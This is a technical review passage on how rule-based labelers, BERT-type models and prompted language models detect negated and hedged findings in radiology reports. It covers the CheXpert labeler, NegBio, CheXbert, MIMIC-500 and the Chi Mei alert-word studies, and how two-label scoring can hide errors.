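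The pneumonia example comes from a real report that also contains the words "No acute pneumonia". The CheXpert labeler still marks the report positive for pneumonia, because it counts the mention in "pneumonia is completely resolved" as positive, and under its combining rule one positive mention overrides any number of negative ones.

"No acute osseous abnormality" rules out a fresh rib fracture without naming it. Leaving fracture blank is correct if the annotators labelled only explicit mentions, but it misses a denial if they recorded what a doctor would conclude. All three systems need a named finding to start from, so adding more negation phrases would not let them detect this denial. They also miss findings whose names are not on their lists. The CheXpert labeler left cardiomegaly blank for "Heart is mildly enlarged" because its list contained "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart"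 alone.

### Where the CheXpert labeler and NegBio disagree

Johnson and colleagues labelled the Boston reports with both programs, so other researchers can compare the two. Liu, Seedat and Ive (2024), in *Modeling disagreement in automatic data labeling for semi-supervised learning*, studied the 65,833 reports to which both programs gave some status for oedema (fluid in the lungs). The programs disagreed on 2,351 of them, just under 4%. "Uncertain" was the most common label among the disputed reports, with 1,317, against 522 for "positive" and 512 for "negative".

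In the disputed reports that the researchers kept for testing, the CheXpert labeler called 63% uncertain and 13% negative, while NegBio called 30% uncertain and 63% negative. The labelers therefore typically disagreed about whether the radiologist had hedged or denied a finding. Johnson and colleagues, who created the labels, gave both programs the CheXpert list of finding names, so the disputes must come from the rules for negation and uncertainty, not from the different ways of finding mentions that Liu and colleagues describe.

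Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of statistical model on the CheXpert labels. The models matched those labels on 80% to 84% of agreed reports but only 47% to 58% of disputed ones. The researchers had no human labels, so they could not tell which program was right more often.

The 96% agreement between the CheXpert labeler and NegBio is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because the CheXpert labeler was developed from NegBio and handles many reports the same way. In the sample that the Boston radiologist checked, the CheXpert labeler called oedema uncertain about 48 times, and the radiologist agreed 6 times. NegBio called it uncertain about 49 times, and the radiologist agreed about 5 times.

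Fracture was a much worse case than oedema. In Johnson and colleagues' published counts, the programs disagreed on 884 of the 5,831 reports with a fracture label, or 15%, and agreed that a fracture was denied in only 880. The checked sample contained eight denied fractures. The CheXpert labeler recognised none of them and NegBio recognised three.

### CheXbert: learning from rules, then from radiologists

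Neural labelers have no phrase list. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) started from a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that had already been trained on a large body of biomedical text. The model turns the whole impression into a list of numbers, and 14 small output layers use those numbers to predict the status of one finding each. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels in a set of example reports.

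Radiologists' labels are expensive, so Smit and colleagues trained their labeler in two steps. They first used 190,460 Stanford reports with labels from the CheXpert labeler, then 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled, plus a reworded copy of each made by translating it into German and back.

After the first step, a model can only be expected to copy the rules, including their mistakes. On unseen Stanford reports, one such model matched the CheXpert labeler's output with an average F1 of 0.977. It made the same errors on "completely resolved", on "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range", and on the removal of a catheter, which both systems recorded as a catheter in place.

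Smit and colleagues found that a first-step model corrected some errors of the rule-based labeler it had learned from. It marked "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain and the "bony fracture" as denied, presumably because it had seen enough similar phrases with correct labels to generalise. It also made new mistakes, such as calling "mild cardiomegaly" uncertain.

The second step corrected the errors on "resolved", on the heart within normal range and on the catheter. The published examples are all ones that CheXbert got right and the rules got wrong, so they don't show which inherited errors remain. A thousand reports may contain few or no examples of a rare wording, in which case the second step wouldn't correct how the rules label it.

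Smit and colleagues also counted correct labels by status on the 687 Boston reports, on which CheXbert's overall score was close to a radiologist's. The table shows how many more labels each model got right than the CheXpert labeler.

| Correct status | After first step only | CheXbert |
|---|---|---|
| Present | −22 | +11 |
| Negated | +14 | +45 |
| Hedged | +16 | +46 |
| Unmentioned | 0 | +29 |
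| Total | +8 | +131 |

These margins are small on about 9,600 labels. Still, a test on present findings alone would have counted only 11 of CheXbert's 131 extra correct labels, and it would have ranked the first-step model behind the rules, although that model was slightly ahead overall.

### medspaCy and CAN-BERT on 984 reports

Su and colleagues compared a rule-based program with a neural one on reports that neither had been built for. They took 1,000 consecutive reports from a large American health system and removed 16 duplicates. About a third were X-ray reports, and the rest were mostly for CT, MRI and ultrasound. Each program classified 2,800 randomly chosen terms as negated or not.

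| | medspaCy (rules) | CAN-BERT (neural) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.356 | 0.768 |
| Recall | 0.795 | 0.785 |
| F1 | 0.492 | 0.777 |
| Specificity | 0.763 | 0.961 |
| Accuracy | 0.768 | 0.936 |

Both programs were right on 2,053 terms and both were wrong on 82. CAN-BERT alone was right on 568 and medspaCy alone on 97, a gap far too large to be chance. (The paper's text gives 387 negated terms and its table 396. The scores match the table.)

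The gap probably overstates the difference between the two approaches. The researchers chose the cut-off for CAN-BERT that worked best on these same terms, which favors it slightly. They also counted the pneumothorax in "No clear pneumothorax" as not negated. A rule triggered by "no" would negate it, and many radiologists would agree with the rule. Some of medspaCy's 569 false negations may reflect this convention, but the paper doesn't break them down. Still, a precision of 0.356 is so low that the convention is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

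### What a prompted language model does differently

The user prompts a language model with the report, a list of findings, the allowed statuses and any conventions, such as treating "cannot exclude" as uncertain. The model writes a status for each finding, and ordinary software reads the answer. Nobody has to compile trigger phrases or label thousands of reports, and the model can handle incomplete sentences and findings that aren't mentioned by a listed name. For example, it can connect "resolved" with the pneumonia before it, or infer from "no acute osseous abnormality" that there is no new fracture. If the prompt doesn't specify whether to make that inference, the model may answer differently from the annotators.

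Lin, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRad*, compared rule-based and neural labelers on 325 liver CT reports from Taiwan. The rule-based NegBio failed on "No imaging evidence of cirrhosis" and on a sentence of the form "No ... nor HCC" (a liver cancer), and its F1 averaged 0.766 over seven findings. GPT-4 averaged 0.887 with no training examples. The gap between them was widest on metastasis (cancer that has spread), where GPT-4 scored 0.738 and NegBio 0.275. A much smaller BERT-type model, which the researchers trained on only 32 labelled reports, averaged 0.892, slightly higher than GPT-4. The reference standard counted suspected findings as positive, so the test covered negation but could not show whether any system distinguishes suspected findings from definite ones.

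Prompted models still miss findings described as "unchanged". *Comparative performance of large language models in structuring head CT radiology reports*, a 2025 study of reports from several Japanese hospitals, attributes 58 missed haemorrhages to descriptions such as "unchanged hemorrhage". The models also missed haemorrhages that reports described as shrinking. In another 63 cases they missed a haemorrhage that the report described clearly, an error that a keyword program would rarely make.

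Hedges also remain difficult for labelers. In that Japanese study, words like "possible" caused errors in labeling both haemorrhage and skull fracture. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, GPT-4o assigned 98.1% to 99.0% of labels correctly but found only some of the findings that people had marked as uncertain.

Plain denials seem to be less of a problem for recent models. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes small language models finetuned on reports of neck fractures. None of their 23 false alarms came from misreading "no fracture"; 12 came from other bone disease, 9 from past surgery or metal hardware, and 2 from rarer causes. Of the 30 fracture cases the models missed, 9 involved equivocal wording.

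Two prompted models can also disagree when they follow the same written conventions. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* compared two such models' labels for nine findings, after merging negated findings with unmentioned ones. The models agreed on all nine in 74.8% of reports, but in only 53.7% of the 914 reports that asserted or hedged at least one finding. Agreement on all nine is a strict test. If disagreements were independent across findings, 53.7% would correspond to about 93% agreement per finding.

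## Chest X-ray benchmarks with four labels and with two

Researchers have tested many of these labelers on the same 687 chest X-ray reports, the hand-labelled sample that Johnson and colleagues took from the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR. Each report has one of four labels (present, negated, hedged or unmentioned) for each of 14 findings. Other benchmarks have only two labels, so their designers must decide whether a hedged finding counts as present or absent. That decision can change a system's score by more than the difference between competing systems. Four labels avoid the problem only if researchers publish a separate score for each label.

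### What the 687 reports contain

In *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?*, Fytas, Breger and colleagues (2024) counted the labels for 13 of the 14 findings, leaving out "no finding", which marks a report without abnormalities.

| Finding | Present | Negated | Hedged | Unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 270 | 82 | 18 | 317 |
| Atelectasis | 197 | 4 | 17 | 469 |
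| Lung opacity | 171 | 23 | 0 | 493 |
| Pneumonia | 78 | 83 | 62 | 464 |
| Fracture | 40 | 8 | 2 | 637 |
| Pneumothorax | 39 | 179 | 8 | 461 |
| All 13 findings | 1,470 | 608 | 157 | 6,696 |

Three-quarters of the labels are blank. Only 157 of the 8,931 labels (1.8%) are hedged, and 62 of those concern pneumonia, so scores for the other hedged findings are based on very few cases. Hedged fracture has two cases, and Fytas and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0 to 1 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on that label.

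The labelling guidelines also allow some doubt within the "present" and "negated" labels; for example, "likely representing pneumonia" counts as present. Fytas and colleagues found that the annotators had labelled phrases like "minimal if any pleural effusion" inconsistently, so even a very careful labeller would lose points on hedged effusions.

Researchers usually score this set as three separate tasks for each finding. In positive extraction, the labeler must identify the reports that assert the finding, and every other report counts as a negative case. In negative extraction it must identify denials, and in uncertainty extraction, hedges. For pneumonia, uncertainty extraction means finding 62 hedged reports among 687. Each task has its own precision, recall and F1.

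Fytas and colleagues then average the three F1 scores for a finding, weighting each by its number of cases, to make their results comparable with those of Irvin and colleagues and Smit and colleagues. Hedged findings have little effect on this average because they make up only about 7% of non-blank labels. If a labeler with an F1 of 0.58 on hedged findings stopped recognising them, its overall score would fall by about 0.04.

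### A score that rises when the hardest class is added

Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model with about 464 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on Boston reports. They compared it with CheXbert and the CheXpert labeler on the 687 reports, and published one set of F1 scores for all three tasks and another that leaves out uncertainty.

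| System | All three tasks | Without uncertainty | Implied uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.9014 | 0.8708 | 0.963 |
| CheXbert | 0.9047 | 0.8733 | 0.968 |
| CheXpert labeler | 0.8864 | 0.8525 | 0.954 |

Adding hedged findings raised every system's score by about three points, although labelers usually handle these findings worst. The last column is inferred, because Abdullah and Kim give no separate score for uncertainty. It assumes that each average is a simple mean of the task scores, so Qwen's uncertainty score would be 3 × 0.9014 − 2 × 0.8708, or 0.963.

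The results for lung opacity and support devices (tubes, pacemakers and similar hardware) support that assumption. None of the 687 reports contains uncertain language about either, so adding uncertainty could not change the scores for these findings if the tasks were weighted by number of cases. But CheXbert's score on support devices rises from 0.760 to 0.840, and its implied uncertainty score is 1.000 on both.

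Abdullah and Kim probably averaged two F1 scores within each task, one for "uncertain" and one for "not uncertain", weighting each by its number of reports. An ordinary F1 would not be 1.000 on a task with no cases to find. The tables also imply an F1 of 0.829 for the CheXpert labeler on hedged pneumonia, but Johnson and colleagues measured the ordinary F1 as 0.473 on the same reports.

Suppose 5 of 100 reports are hedged and a labeler never assigns the label "uncertain". Its F1 is 0 on the hedged class and 0.974 on the other class, where its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.95. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.974 + 0.05 × 0, or 0.926, which is a high score for a labeler that misses every hedged report.

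Hedges are rarer than 5% in the 687 reports, so the effect is stronger. Based on the counts from Fytas and colleagues, a labeler that never used the label "uncertain" would average about 0.976 over the 14 findings, higher than the implied score of any of the three systems. Adding uncertainty lowered the systems' scores only on pneumonia, which is hedged in 9% of the reports. That labeler would score 0.867 on pneumonia, compared with an implied 0.875 for CheXbert and 0.858 for Qwen. These figures are not evidence that the Qwen model recognises hedged findings, though it may.

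The same formula would also inflate scores on the other two tasks. A program that left every label blank would average about 0.88 over the 13 findings that Fytas and colleagues counted, compared with 0.889 for the CheXpert labeler and 0.906 for Qwen. It is odd that real labelers score so close to this, because the results of Fytas and colleagues imply that the CheXpert labeler has an F1 of about 0.87 on asserted atelectasis in these reports. Some further choice in Abdullah and Kim's scoring may have lowered the scores.

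Abdullah and Kim conclude that their model performs about as well as CheXbert, and a paired test across the 14 findings found no significant difference (P = 0.35). Two other points complicate the comparison. Fytas and colleagues warn that the public version of CheXbert was fine-tuned on unspecified Boston reports, which may include some of the 687. Abdullah and Kim also call their training reports expert-labelled in the abstract, but their methods section describes labels from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, nearly all of which came from rule-based programs. A model trained on those labels would also have learned how the programs treat hedges.

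### Two labels: the MIMIC-500 set

In *CheX-GPT*, Gu, You and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark with two labels, "positive" and "not positive". Their radiologists labelled 500 Boston reports, known as MIMIC-500, for 13 findings, with separate labels for the findings section and the impression. In *Is Open-Source There Yet?*, Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) also scored yes or no, mainly on 500 reports from Massachusetts General Hospital, and merged the statuses in the same way.

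| Test | Negated | Hedged | Unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 687 Boston reports | own label | own label | own label |
| Gu and colleagues, MIMIC-500 | not positive | positive | not positive |
| Dorfner and colleagues, Massachusetts General | no | yes | no |

Both two-label tests use ordinary reports, in which radiologists rule out many findings, so they don't test classifiers only on positive findings. But a classifier that labels "pneumonia cannot be excluded" as definite pneumonia gets full credit on both.

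Gu and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that finding positives is the essential task and that the line between uncertain and positive is unclear. They counted even low-probability phrases as positive, because judging how much doubt a phrase expresses is subjective. That rule is easy to apply consistently, but it would not suit a hospital that wants to handle suspected and confirmed findings differently.

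Gu and colleagues' labeler, CheX-GPT, is a BERT-type model trained on 50,000 reports labeled by GPT-4. On the impressions in MIMIC-500, its average F1 over the ten findings that all the labelers share was 92.8 (out of 100), compared with 79.9 for CheXbert. The size of this gap depends on how CheXbert's "uncertain" label is counted. Gu and colleagues write that they counted it as positive, to match their reference standard, but the scores in their main results table count only "positive". An appendix gives both versions. When "uncertain" counts as positive, CheXbert's average rises to 84.8, which reduces the gap from about 13 points to 8.

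CheXbert's score for atelectasis on the impressions rises from 79.5 under the main table's rule to 98.5 under the other, which equals CheX-GPT's score. Radiologists often name atelectasis as one possible explanation for an opacity. CheXbert labelled many of those mentions "uncertain", and the main table counts each of those labels as a miss.

Some of the remaining gap comes from definitions, because CheX-GPT learned the conventions of Gu and colleagues, who wrote the test. They count "blunting of the costophrenic angle", a change at the edge of the lung that is usually due to fluid, as a pleural lesion, and the older labelers don't. This is a main reason why CheXbert scored 39.5 on pleural lesions in the findings sections and CheX-GPT scored 92.9.

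GPT-4 misread some negations in MIMIC-500. Without worked examples in its prompt, it marked pneumothorax as present in "No reaccumulation of pleural fluid or development of pneumothorax" and consolidation as present in "No definite focal consolidation identified". Gu and colleagues added 20 examples, chosen partly to correct errors like these. On the findings sections, average precision rose from 82.2 to 91.5, while recall rose only from 90.1 to 90.6. Some of the gain in precision may have had other causes, but a test of recall on asserted findings would have shown almost none of the improvement.

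In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4 assign all four statuses and compared its labels with CheXbert's. They had no human labels for this, so the figures measure agreement, not accuracy. In the findings sections, GPT-4 labelled 214 findings uncertain, and CheXbert gave 71 of them the same label. In the impressions, CheXbert matched 64 of GPT-4's 226 uncertain labels. Gu and colleagues found only one wording, "not excluded", that both systems consistently labelled uncertain. GPT-4 also labelled findings uncertain when the report described them as "stable" or "unchanged", as the prompt instructed, but CheXbert often labelled those positive.

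The two systems also labeled denials in the impressions differently, but for another reason. Of 483 findings that GPT-4 labeled negative, CheXbert left 403 blank. Many of these came from blanket statements such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which GPT-4 treated as a denial of every finding on the list. A two-label test counts both negative and blank as "not positive", so it would not show this difference.

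### Yes or no at Massachusetts General

Dorfner and colleagues tested whether hospitals could replace GPT-4 with open models, which hospitals can run on their own computers. They ran five open models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of chest X-ray reports. The first set was 450 Boston reports from the public ImaGenome dataset, which they scored for four findings. The second was the 500 reports from Massachusetts General. Two medical students labelled these "yes", "maybe" or "no" for 13 findings, and a radiologist settled disagreements. For the main results, Dorfner and colleagues converted each model's "maybe" to "yes".

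With a couple of worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached a micro F1 of 0.984 on the ImaGenome reports, and the best open model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, reached 0.970. Micro F1 pools the decisions on all findings into one score. Here it must count correct "no" answers as well as correct "yes" answers, which makes it the same as accuracy. If it counted only the "yes" decisions, it could not exceed the best score on any single finding, but the smaller Llama 2 13B had a micro F1 of 0.946 without examples, while its scores on the four findings ranged from 0.606 to 0.876.

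Based on the published counts, answering "no" to every question would have scored 0.82 on the ImaGenome reports and 0.84 on the Massachusetts General ones. Dorfner and colleagues also report macro F1, the plain average of the scores for each finding, which separates the systems much more clearly. On ImaGenome, the CheXpert labeler was five points behind GPT-4 in micro F1 (0.931 against 0.984) but 21 points behind in macro F1 (0.745 against 0.955). Part of the macro F1 gap comes from pneumothorax, which was recorded as present in only nine of the 450 reports and on which the CheXpert labeler scored 0.462.

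*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) also relies on accuracy. On 692 Boston reports with 14 labels each, the CheXpert labeler was right on 90.2% of labels and GPT-4 on 91.6%. But GPT-4's score is based on 7,336 labels, equivalent to 524 complete reports, while the CheXpert labeler's is based on all 9,688. The missing quarter of GPT-4's labels could easily account for the 1.4-point difference. The study also found that overall accuracy hid weaker results in older patients, with the CheXpert labeler and two other tools making the most errors in patients over 80.

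In the Massachusetts General data, too, the yes-or-no score for pneumonia depends heavily on how hedged reports are counted. The annotators labelled 25 reports "yes" for pneumonia, 59 "maybe" and 416 "no". Merging "yes" and "maybe" produced 84 positive reports, 70% of them hedged. GPT-4's F1 of 0.933 on pneumonia therefore mostly measures whether it answered "yes" or "maybe" to reports that express doubt.

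Dorfner and colleagues also scored the three labels separately, using kappa, and the order of the models changed. On pneumonia, Llama 2 70B had a higher yes-or-no F1 than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B (0.915 against 0.869), but a lower kappa when "maybe" was its own class (0.704 against 0.788). On atelectasis, Llama 2 70B had one of the two highest F1 scores, 0.982, and CheXbert had 0.978, but CheXbert had the higher three-label kappa (0.925 against 0.839). A hospital that only needed to gather every possible case might reasonably choose Llama, but the yes-or-no scores would mislead a hospital that wanted to separate suspected cases from definite ones.

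Some models also hedged in their answers, writing "Possible" or "Suspect" instead of a permitted label. Dorfner and colleagues converted every label outside the template to "no" so that the answers would be computer-readable. Qwen1.5-72B answered "Possible" for pneumonia 30 times on the ImaGenome reports, and its F1 on that finding was 0.500 without examples. If it had written "Maybe", which the template allowed, these answers would have counted as "yes". It isn't known how many of the 30 would then have been right, but the low score is at least partly the result of the formatting rule. Anyone scoring a language model this way should publish how many answers fell outside the template and how they were scored.

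### Six hospitals and one prompt

Later work continued to use yes-or-no scoring. In *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), six institutions each collected 500 reports, 100 for each of five diagnostic categories. All six ran the same prompt on a language model installed on their own computers and compared its answers with labels from local investigators. Klenske, who covered the study for the daily newspaper of the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting, lists the categories as liver metastases, bleeding around the brain, pneumonia, neck fracture and brain tumour progression.

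The researchers compared eight models at one site. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an accuracy of about 95%, and two other sites got similar results with it. Testing at several hospitals gives better evidence that a prompt will work elsewhere than testing at one, since radiologists at different hospitals word their reports differently.

Pneumonia was among the harder categories, which Klenske attributes to ambiguous wording in the reports. The prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", and neither was correct for a report that said "possibly pneumonia". The investigators who wrote the reference labels also had to choose one or the other. Neck fractures and bleeding are probably easier to confirm or rule out on a scan, whereas pneumonia on a chest X-ray often looks like atelectasis or fluid.

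The 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of each 100 reports denied the diagnosis, which neither the abstract nor Klenske gives.

### What separate scores reveal

Fytas and colleagues object to the two-label approach, naming CheX-GPT and Dorfner and colleagues as examples. Their main concern is that it merges unmentioned findings with negated ones. Radiologists sometimes leave out findings that are visible on the X-ray, so a dataset that merges the two will label some images as free of a finding they show.

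This objection matters most when the labels will train an image model. Someone searching for patients with a definite pneumothorax can usually ignore the difference between a denial and an omission, because neither would put a patient on the list. Even then, the merged score can't show whether the labeler recognized the denials or answered "no" whenever it was unsure.

Fytas and colleagues tested four language models on the 687 reports with all four labels. They also built RadPert, which applies rules to the output of RadGraph, a neural model that marks each observation in a report as present, absent or uncertain. In their combined method, RadPrompt, the language model labels the report and then receives a second prompt that shows which labels match RadPert's and quotes the sentence behind each mismatch. The model can then keep or change its labels.

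The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the 13 findings with common findings counting more.

| System | Present | Negated | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadPert (rules) | 0.824 | 0.872 | 0.530 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.785 | 0.544 | 0.513 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.814 | 0.622 | 0.498 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.837 | 0.532 | 0.546 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.579 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with RadPrompt | 0.846 | 0.867 | 0.564 |

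Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet scored barely below GPT-4 Turbo on present findings but 30 points below it on negated ones. The contrast was clearest for pneumothorax. On asserted pneumothorax, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.895 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.891, so the two would have looked equal in a test of positive findings alone. On denied pneumothorax, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.638 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.937.

Fytas and colleagues explain that every model except GPT-4 Turbo often answered "No" for findings that the report never mentioned, although the prompt asked for "Undefined". Claude 3 Sonnet was probably making this error rather than misreading "no pneumothorax" as a pneumothorax, which would have lowered its score on asserted cases. Since 461 reports don't mention pneumothorax and 179 rule it out, often answering "No" for unmentioned findings sharply lowers precision on negated cases. A two-label test would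 not have counted these answers as errors. Hints from RadPert largely corrected the problem, raising Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 on negated findings from 0.532 to 0.862.

The hints did not measurably improve GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on hedged findings, which went from 0.579 to 0.564, well within the margin of error. No system in the table reached 0.6. RadPert follows RadGraph in marking any degree of doubt as uncertain, but the guidelines for the 687 reports do not. RadPert often labeled hedged effusions "uncertain" where the annotators had chosen "present" or "negated". Some apparent errors on hedged findings are therefore disagreements about what counts as uncertain, and with only one set of labels for each report, the scores can't separate these from misreadings. Fytas and colleagues hope to add labels from several annotators to measure how often people disagree.

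These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones are probably better at following an instruction to leave unmentioned findings blank. It is less clear whether they would score much higher on hedged findings, because the reference labels for those are inconsistent.

Fytas and colleagues also tried their method on 650 reports from Cambridge University Hospitals, labelled by one radiologist under the same guidelines. They could not send these reports to outside companies, so they tested only RadPert and Llama 2. RadPert's weighted F1 on pneumothorax fell from 0.898 in Boston to 0.626 in Cambridge. Of the 247 Cambridge reports that mention pneumothorax, 237 deny it, so nearly all of that drop must come from denials. RadGraph was trained on Boston reports, and British radiologists may phrase their denials in ways that are rare in those reports.

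On the Cambridge reports, hints from RadPert raised Llama 2's F1 on denials for nine of the 13 findings, for example from 0.579 to 0.835 on cardiomegaly. But F1 fell from 0.730 to 0.610 on denied pneumothorax, from 0.758 to 0.532 on denied effusion, and from 0.556 to 0.035 on denials of other pleural findings. Those three account for 58% of the Cambridge denials, so the average weighted by frequency hardly changed, from 0.617 to 0.607. F1 on asserted pneumothorax also hardly changed, from 0.618 to 0.607. The set has only eight such reports, so a test on positives could not have detected a real difference.

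## Negated alert words in reports from three hospital branches in Taiwan

The chest X-ray benchmarks score a classifier on its conclusions about a patient, while an alert system only has to decide whether a particular word in a report deserves a clinician's attention. Chi Mei Hospital, which has three branches in southern Taiwan, keeps a list of important words. When a radiologist uses one, the hospital's software can highlight it on the screen or send a pager message.

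Kung-Hsun Weng, a radiologist at the hospital, led two studies of the false alerts that negated phrases such as "no fracture" can trigger. In 2023 Weng and colleagues tested rule-based programs and BERT-type models. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, published in October 2026, uses the same reports and adds three prompted language models.

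### How many alerts were false

Both studies use twelve of the hospital's alert words: bleeding, consolidation, dissection (a tear in an artery wall), extravasation (leakage from a blood vessel), fracture, infarct (tissue that has died for lack of blood), metastasis, pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen), pneumothorax, pulmonary TB, thrombosis and tumor. Weng and colleagues searched reports from 2012 to 2022 for these words and selected 6,000 in English. About 42% were X-ray reports, 36% CT and 11% MRI. The reports covered all parts of the body, and 78 doctors wrote them.

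Because the researchers chose the reports by keyword search, nearly every negative case is a hard negative. But the proportions also depend on the search. The researchers drew 5,000 reports with seven of the words and 1,000 with the other five, a mix that may not match the hospital's daily flow of alerts.

A radiologist marked every denial in the reports, along with doubtful remarks unrelated to any abnormality. Of the 11,480 occurrences of alert words, 4,529 (39%) fell inside the marked text. The share varied widely from word to word.

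| Alert word | Occurrences | Negated or irrelevant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,288 | 976 | 76% |
| Fracture | 2,161 | 992 | 46% |
| Tumor | 2,698 | 1,025 | 38% |
| Infarct | 1,364 | 514 | 38% |
| Metastasis | 1,876 | 450 | 24% |
| Dissection | 673 | 147 | 22% |
| All twelve words | 11,480 | 4,529 | 39% |

If every mention of "pneumothorax" in the Taiwan reports triggered an alert, there would be about three false alerts for each justified one, compared with more than four in the Boston collection.

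The 2026 paper's statement that up to 40% of highlighted terms can be false positives comes from the 39% figure, which would apply if software highlighted every alert word. Neither study observed clinicians, so neither tested whether they stop trusting alerts when 40% are false positives.

For the 2026 study, the researchers shuffled the 6,000 reports and set aside 1,200 for testing. The test reports contained 2,385 occurrences of the alert words. The published recall figures cover 1,160 of these, or about 49%: 982 in ordinary negated sentences, 169 in symbolic or telegraphic denials such as "(–) Metastasis", and 9 in irrelevant speculation.

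That share is probably too high, because a random fifth of the reports should not differ by nine points from the whole collection. The researchers counted the 2,385 occurrences with a language-processing program called spaCy but scored the models with a separate keyword search, which may have found more. If the true share were 39%, there would be about 2,940 occurrences. On either count, a large minority of the alerts would have been false.

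### Masking the report and scoring what is left

The Chi Mei researchers asked the models to remove any text that should not cause an alert, rather than to give a status for each finding, and then checked which alert words were left. Here is a short invented report.

> Fracture of the left sixth rib without displacement. No pneumothorax. Metastasis (–).

A correct answer removes "without displacement", "No pneumothorax" and "Metastasis (–)" and keeps the rest. For each removal, the prompt also asked the language models to name the type of negation and the words that signalled it.

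Language models do not always copy text exactly, so software compares the model's version with the original. It finds the alignment that needs the fewest edits and, if several tie, chooses the one that breaks up the fewest words. It then replaces everything the model removed with blank spaces and discards anything the model added, so an invented sentence can't create an alert. BERT-type models instead label each piece of the original report "keep" or "remove", and the software blanks out the pieces labeled "remove".

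The last step searches for the twelve words. The system would raise an alert for any word still visible, but not for one replaced by blanks. In the invented report, only "fracture" should remain.

Scoring by keyword ignores differences that don't matter to an alert system. A model that removes "No US evidence of thrombosis" gets the same credit as one that also removes "at bilateral lower extremities", since both mask the word "thrombosis". But the score covers only these twelve words, and three of them (tumor, metastasis and fracture) make up 61% of the occurrences in the 2026 test set. Pulmonary TB occurs twice and bleeding six times, so a model could misread every occurrence of both with almost no effect on its F1.

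Precision and recall also have unusual meanings here, because the "positive" class is a word that the model should mask. A false negative leaves "no fracture" visible and causes a false alert. A false positive masks a real fracture, so the alert system misses it. Low precision is therefore the more dangerous fault, although the clinician can still read the full report.

### A perfect recall from highlighting everything

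The 2023 study also scored the task with the words that deserved an alert as the positive class, and it included a baseline that highlighted every alert word. The table gives those scores for the 1,000 test reports, with the F1 for detecting negated or irrelevant words in the last column.

| Method | Alert precision | Alert recall | Alert F1 | Negation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight every word | 0.752 | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0 |
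| NegBio | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.945 | 0.826 |
| NegEx | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.972 | 0.921 |
| NegBERT | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.981 |
| ALBERT | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.991 |

NegBERT is a neural negation detector from 2020, and ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT. (The zero is a calculation: a program that never marks a word as negated finds none of the negated ones.)

Highlighting every alert word gives higher alert recall than ALBERT and much higher recall than both rule-based programs, although one in four of its highlights is wrong. Its alert F1 of 0.859 also looks respectable for a program that ignores context. NegBio's F1 also depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. On the same output, it is 0.945 for alerts and 0.826 for negation.

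The test was fairly demanding because the researchers had collected the training and test reports with different sets of alert words. ALBERT's F1 for individual pieces of text fell from 0.992 on the validation reports to 0.958 on the test reports. The 2026 study removed this separation by shuffling the collection, so its training data included all twelve words.

Weng and colleagues had also adapted the programs in the table to the hospital, by editing the rules of NegEx and NegBio and retraining NegBERT on their own reports. Before these changes, negation F1 was 0.889 for NegEx, 0.587 for NegBio and 0.393 for NegBERT. NegBio's developers had measured 0.944 on chest X-ray reports, though part of the gap comes from different labelling conventions.

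Several remaining errors came from typing habits. NegEx missed the denial in "1.No evidence of tumor" because the missing space joined "No" to the number. In 21 of its 87 errors, NegEx failed to recognise a trigger. Another 37 involved speculative sentences, where NegEx treated all doubt alike and the hospital's rules did not. Those 37 errors reflect a difference in definitions more than a misreading of the text.

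### GPT-5.3 Chat, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus

The 2026 researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus the same prompt with ten worked examples. They compared these language models with three BERT-type models, which they trained on up to 4,200 human-labeled reports.

GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 of 0.974, Gemma 4 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus 0.950. The three BERT-type models, each under its best training conditions, scored between 0.982 and 0.985. With at least 1,260 training reports, they led GPT-5.3 Chat by an average of 0.009 (confidence interval 0.000 to 0.017), so the evidence for a difference is borderline at best. With 840 or fewer reports, the human-trained models had no significant advantage over GPT-5.3 Chat, Gemma 4 or Qwen3.6-Plus.

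A radiologist refined the prompt using GPT-5.3 Chat, which may have favoured that model. Small adjustments for the other two models raised Qwen3.6-Plus's F1 from 0.836 to 0.858 and lowered Gemma 4's from 0.878 to 0.858, but this test used only about 80 development reports and no worked examples.

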